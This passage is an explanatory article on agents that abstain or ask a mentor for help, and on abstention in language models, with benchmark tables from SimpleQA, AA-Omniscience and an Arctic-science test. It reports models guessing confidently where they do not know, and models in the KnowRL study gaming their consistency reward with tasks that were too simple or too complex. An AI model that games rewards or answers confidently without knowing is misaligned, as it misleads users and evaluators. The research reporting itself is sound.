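A simulation shows how far the proofs are from practice. The mentor worked for a travel agency and had three fussy clients. For each one, she chose four features of a restaurant, such as whether it had a Michelin star. She varied her choices, and a client would leave if the pattern became clearly wrong. The imitator had about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 questions on average, or about one for every 25 requests from clients, and no client left.

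The theorem's bound is too high to be useful in this example. If all the policies start with equal probabilities, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768. The guarantee about unlikely events is also useful here only if the mentor's own chance of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

Cohen and colleagues say a main weakness is the assumption that the set contains the mentor's policy, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person to some degree.

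### Making each mistake cheap

A KWIK learner avoids mistakes altogether, whereas Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow a few mistakes but ensure that none is likely to be disastrous. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its only feedback is the action the mentor would take, which it sees when it asks for help.

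They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, which they call local generalization. If two inputs are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most L·d, where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually suits a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle, with an average of 1 in 40,000 if L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. It chooses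 the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

In this example, 10,000 questions would be enough, but an adversary that knows how many questions the agent will ask can use more sections. Plaut and colleagues prove that, if the mentor's policy is unrestricted, any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

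The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are partly random, so that the adversary can't concentrate them too much on any small region. The agent has two reasons to ask:

- It asks at random times and uses the answers to learn which policies in the class match the mentor's.
- It asks whenever the current input is too far from every past question on which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

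The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

Local generalization lets the agent rely on a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a weaker requirement than a finite K(H). Without local generalization, any deviation from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, as a KWIK learner does. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible for some classes of finite VC dimension, even with partly random inputs.

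Their paper ended with an open question about MDPs with irreversible actions, where an agent must earn a high reward as well as avoid traps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answered it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and then follows its own path. If the agent falls into a trap, its loss includes every reward that the mentor goes on to earn. The agent's total loss and the number of questions it asks still approach zero as a share of the number of steps, even with infinitely many states.

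The proof builds the agent in stages. Any good algorithm for ordinary online learning can be converted into one that learns only from the mentor's answers to its questions. Adding the distance rule makes that algorithm avoid catastrophes, and any algorithm that avoids them in the general setting also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP. Better algorithms for ordinary online learning could therefore improve the result.

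### Finite, logarithmic or merely rare

The guarantees differ in how many questions they allow. In the table, T is the number of rounds and n is the input dimension.

| Agent | Main assumptions | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK learner with noise-free labels | The mentor's policy is in H, and K(H) is finite | At most K(H), ever |
| Kosoy | Finite states, actions and hypotheses; a safe advisor | With high probability, a finite number that grows as the fourth root of the horizon |
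| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's policy is in a countable set | Order T^(2/3) or less; may never end |
| Cohen and Hutter | The world and the mentor are in countable sets | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Local generalization; a learnable class of policies | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

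None of these agents has a logarithmic limit. Error-free learners have one when the inputs are random and the star number is finite, as with the expense claims.

An agent can still ask many questions even if the rate at which it asks them falls toward zero. With one dimension and a million rounds, the last formula gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of the rounds. With ten dimensions, it gives about 530,000, or more than half, and the formula above it gives about 720,000. These figures leave out constant factors. So when situations differ in many respects, Plaut and colleagues' agents become self-sufficient only in principle.

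### When the mentor errs, changes or answers late

If a KWIK learner is learning the mentor's policy, a mentor who is consistently wrong doesn't make its answers inaccurate, because its task is to predict the mentor's decisions, including the bad ones. Occasional mistakes do more damage, because one label that departs from that policy can make an enumeration learner discard the true hypothesis.

A guarantee that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor means little if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose a mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each step. Over 10,000 steps, its chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 22,000, so even an agent certain to cause a catastrophe would have only a slightly lower chance of avoiding one than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid applications that lack a nearly always safe mentor. Kosoy's assumptions allow the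 advisor to perform poorly but not to take even one fatal action.

The kind of help the learner requests also matters. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognize it when someone else proposes it. A mentor may therefore be safe when asked "what would you do?" but might approve a disaster when asked "may I do this?"

The problem is harder if the mentor's rule can change. Once the office agent has worked out the manager's limit, it has no reason to ask again. If the manager later lowers the limit, the agent keeps paying claims under the old one and never gets a correction. If the agent instead allows for one change at an unknown time, the limit might have changed just before any given claim, so to avoid ever making an error it would have to ask about every claim until the change happened.

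Random checks are a practical compromise. If the agent asks about 1% of claims at random, it will notice a new limit after an average of about 100 affected claims. But it will make errors until then, and it will ask roughly 10,000 questions per million claims, so the total number of questions is no longer bounded. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues allows for mentors whose policies change over time, provided that its set of candidate policies includes one that changes in the same way.

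The KWIK protocol also assumes that each answer arrives before the next question. If answers arrive D rounds late, the learner may abstain up to D + 1 times before an answer takes effect, so the limit on abstentions rises from K(H) to (D + 1)K(H). If the manager replies after 50 more claims, the office agent may have to hold up to 51,000 claims instead of 1,000. The agent can avoid sending duplicate questions, but the claimants still have to wait.

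The agent needs something harmless to do while it waits for the mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and must choose between doing nothing, which gives a reward of 0, and acting, which gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Doing nothing gives the agent no information, so it can learn only by taking risks. A KWIK learner, by contrast, gets a label only when it abstains.

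Liaw and Plaut study an agent without a mentor that starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, where similar situations have similar payoffs. They show that if the agent always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. If every situation is very far from familiar ones, the agent can't learn safely. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where past results don't show that acting is harmful. When situations are random draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step falls to zero, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Caution can therefore replace a mentor only when most situations aren't too unusual.

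### Harm that can't be undone

A KWIK guarantee suits situations where even one wrong yes-or-no answer would be unacceptable. But when the learner predicts a probability, each prediction may be off by up to ε, and these small errors can add up.

If ε is 0.01, the learner can predict that an action is perfectly safe when its true chance of causing a disaster is 1%. An agent that takes such an action 1,000 times will almost certainly cause a disaster. To be safe over a long life, the agent needs to know that the chance is tiny, and learning this from outcomes is slow. Even if the action never goes wrong, it takes about 3,000 trials to be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000.

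A mentor who already knows that an action is dangerous can say so in one answer, which is a reason for an agent to learn the mentor's decisions instead of estimating the risk from outcomes. But the agent then relies on the mentor's judgement, which may be based on no more experience than the agent has.

### A mentor's policy outside the class

All of these guarantees except Liaw and Plaut's require the agent to have the right hypothesis on its list. If the office manager also refuses all claims for alcohol, and the agent considers only limits on the amount, it will eventually pay for wine without asking. Agnostic KWIK learning allows for hypotheses that are wrong by up to a known maximum error, but a limit on the amount isn't even approximately right about wine claims under that limit, because the manager refuses them all.

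A larger list is safer but makes the agent ask more questions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list containing every computable world-model is large enough to make the assumption harmless, but the agent then becomes intractable, and there is no finite limit on the number of questions it may ask.

The distance rule in Plaut and colleagues' agents still gives some protection when the class is wrong. The agent acts by itself only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation, so local generalization limits how much risk each mistake adds, whatever policy the mentor follows. But the number of mistakes is no longer limited. With one dimension, a million rounds and L = 1, each mistake could add up to 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe, so an agent that erred on a tenth of the rounds could be almost certain to cause one.

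The rule also needs a measure of distance that reflects the relevant differences between situations. Plaut and colleagues require only that the agent can measure how far the current situation is from past ones, and they suggest that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs could do this. If such a method rated a bottle of wine and a sandwich as similar expenses, the agent wouldn't be prompted to ask.

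### More questions than anyone can answer

A limit on the number of questions doesn't help if a person can't answer that many. An error-free learner may need 1,048,575 answers to predict whether the machine with 20 switches will start. A mentor who spent ten seconds on each answer and worked eight hours a day would need about a year.

Demonstrations can avoid this problem because a teacher can choose an informative example, whereas a KWIK mentor answers only the questions that come up. If the agent only has to start the machine, one demonstration of a working setting is enough, even though the agent still can't predict what most other settings will do.

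This works only where the agent needs just one good way of acting. An agent that has to judge whatever case comes next, such as a new expense claim or patient, needs accurate predictions for every case. If its judgements come from a neural network, the known bounds don't help, since even one ReLU unit with 20 inputs can require nearly ten million answers.

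## Neural networks that abstain without a guarantee

Enumeration answers only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees. For a neural network, the version space is every setting of the weights that fits the training data. A modern language model has billions of weights, so no one can list these settings to check whether they agree.

The two-search test avoids the list. For each new input, a learner would try to train two networks that fit all the data, one that answers yes on that input and one that answers no. But training doesn't always find a suitable network when one exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. Large networks are also flexible enough to fit almost any labels, so both searches would usually succeed and the learner would abstain on nearly every new input. This is in line with the exponential bounds for even a single ReLU unit.

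Developers therefore use substitutes that estimate where a network is reliable. None of them limits the total number of abstentions, because a KWIK bound depends on the learner receiving a label each time it abstains. A deployed language model usually receives no label, and its weights stay the same after it outputs "I don't know", so it may abstain on the same question indefinitely.

### Agreement among a few networks

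An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, for example from different random starting weights. The system answers when they agree and otherwise abstains. This is enumeration with a handful of hypotheses instead of the whole version space, and it assumes that some members will differ wherever the data don't determine the answer. Khani and colleagues could prove that two random word assignments were enough because their hypotheses were linear. No such proof covers neural networks in general, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

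A version that takes less computation compares several answers from one language model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his co-authors tried it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The table compares this check with ordinary use. The wrong-answer rates are differences between published scores, so they are accurate to about a percentage point.

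| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Share of given answers that were wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also withheld some right answers. The models made the remaining errors consistently, so checking for agreement can't detect them. A KWIK learner with δ = 0.05 would have a 95% chance of making no errors across all 4,326 questions.

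### Distance from the training data

A system can also abstain on inputs that are far from all its training data, as the Gaussian-process learner does where its variance is high. Like the distance rule for asking a mentor, this assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. It can work for photographs taken in unusually thick fog. But a question about an obscure person's birthday looks almost the same as one about Einstein's, so the system may not abstain, even though knowing Einstein's birthday doesn't help it answer.

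In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed arbitrary facts of this kind in base models, which have learned only to reproduce the statistics of a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time, even if the text contains no errors. The result doesn't apply to a model that always outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors but doesn't reproduce the statistics of the text. A KWIK learner would treat birthdays as a memorization problem and abstain once for each new name.

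### A model's own confidence

A language model can output its confidence as a percentage, or a developer can ask it whether its answer is correct and read off the probability it assigns to "yes", which researchers call P(True). Neither number is reliable until the developer calibrates it by checking, on labelled questions, how often answers with a given score were right.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested P(True) on 12 versions of four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He calibrated it on questions from the same set he used for testing. The system then answered only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold.

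| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The threshold worked roughly as intended, but the strictest setting abstained on 96% of questions and still got about one answer in nine wrong.

Moon then calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on PopQA, which covers subjects from famous to obscure. The 75% threshold let through 29% of answers, and the average score was worse than if the models had never answered. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models abstained too often. Calibrated confidence can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs, where an agent most needs it.

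### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses any confidence score to make predictions that carry a guarantee. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the network didn't train on. For each one, the developer computes a score for how badly the network's output fits the correct label, then finds the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than that value.

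If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the returned set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. The argument resembles the leave-one-out proof for error-free learners with random inputs. It holds for any network, however poor, and doesn't require a hypothesis class that contains the truth, which is an advantage over KWIK learning.

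A system could answer when the set contains one label and abstain when it contains several, but the 90% guarantee applies to the sets, not to the answers. Suppose the set contains both labels for 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions, so it always includes the correct one. If half of the other 200 sets contain only the wrong label, the method still meets its 90% target, but half of the system's answers are wrong.

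Unlike KWIK learning, conformal prediction also allows a steady rate of errors and any number of sets with several labels.

Li and colleagues (2011) rule out conformal prediction for their setting because it assumes exchangeable inputs, which an exploring agent doesn't get. In the navigation problem, for example, an agent that calibrated its bad estimate on the middle path would find no error.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

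Developers can also train a language model to abstain, but most tests of these models reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives an answer with factual errors.

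"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, which approximates KWIK's ban on wrong yes/no answers. The rule doesn't limit the number of abstentions.

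Two of OpenAI's models show how much the scoring matters. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they had these results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong, so abstaining reduced its right answers by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56 points. When it could abstain, more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

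Stating a threshold helps only if the model follows it. The four larger models in the two-answer experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. Moon found that his smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. These models were already abstaining on nearly everything, which left little room for an increase, but the rates of four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also rose by at most 3.4 points.

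Other changes in wording can have large effects. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user raised one open model's abstention rate by 41 points when the evidence was neutral. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the user asked the model to confirm a claim, and the scoring counted replies that it couldn't as abstentions.

### Training a model to judge its own limits

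*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to judge which tasks they can do. Each model proposed tasks that it classed as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judged each task eight more times. Its reward was the share of those eight judgements that matched the majority.

The reward measures consistency, not accuracy. No one checked whether the model could do the tasks, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward. Kale and Dhami did notice the models raising their rewards with tasks that were too simple or too complex, and added filters to remove such tasks.

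They measured the results in two ways after 30 rounds of training:

- **Self-consistency.** The models proposed new tasks and then judged them again. The share of consistent results rose from 34% to 43% for Llama and from 39% to 48% for Qwen. Kale and Dhami describe these gains as 28% and 23%, which are relative increases.
- **An outside test.** On 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, the F1 score, which combines how many cases a model detects with how often its detections are right, rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for Qwen.

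If the score measures how well the models detect unanswerable questions, calling every question unanswerable would score 67% on this balanced sample. After training, Llama was still below that level and Qwen was barely above it. The outside test also uses questions that no one can answer, whereas a KWIK learner has to recognize answerable questions that cannot be answered from its own data.

A reward can instead depend on whether the answer is correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

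A small change in the prompt can undo abstention learned in this way. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, it answered only 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words", an instruction unrelated to confidence, it answered 93% to 94%. He tried one main training method on one model, so other methods may do better. But a KWIK guarantee would have to hold for every input, including reworded ones.

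### How often current models abstain

AA-Omniscience is a factual benchmark of about 6,000 questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of questions and abstained on at most 9%. In April, the most accurate model was GPT-5.5, with 57% and an index of 20, so it was wrong on about 37%.

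The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that always abstained would score 0%, so the rate, like KWIK's accuracy requirement, is useful only alongside a measure of how often the model answers.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. In one version, the four included the right answer, and in the other, a false option replaced it. Each model answered both versions three times. The shares of right and wrong answers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from other published rates.

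| Model | Right, when the right answer was present | Wrong | Abstained | Chose a false option when the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6% | 91% |
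| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 99% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false. KWIK rules don't treat an abstention as an error, so by that standard GPT-6 Astra came closest to the accuracy requirement in the first version, with about 92% of its answers right. But it abstained on nearly two thirds of the questions.

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If GPT-6 Astra had known the answers to the 34% of questions it got right, removing those answers should have raised its abstention rate by about 34 points, but the rate rose by 11. The model apparently often chose the most plausible option without establishing that it was true.

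AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. The test also used a single prompt and a multiple-choice format, so the rates may differ for open-ended questions.
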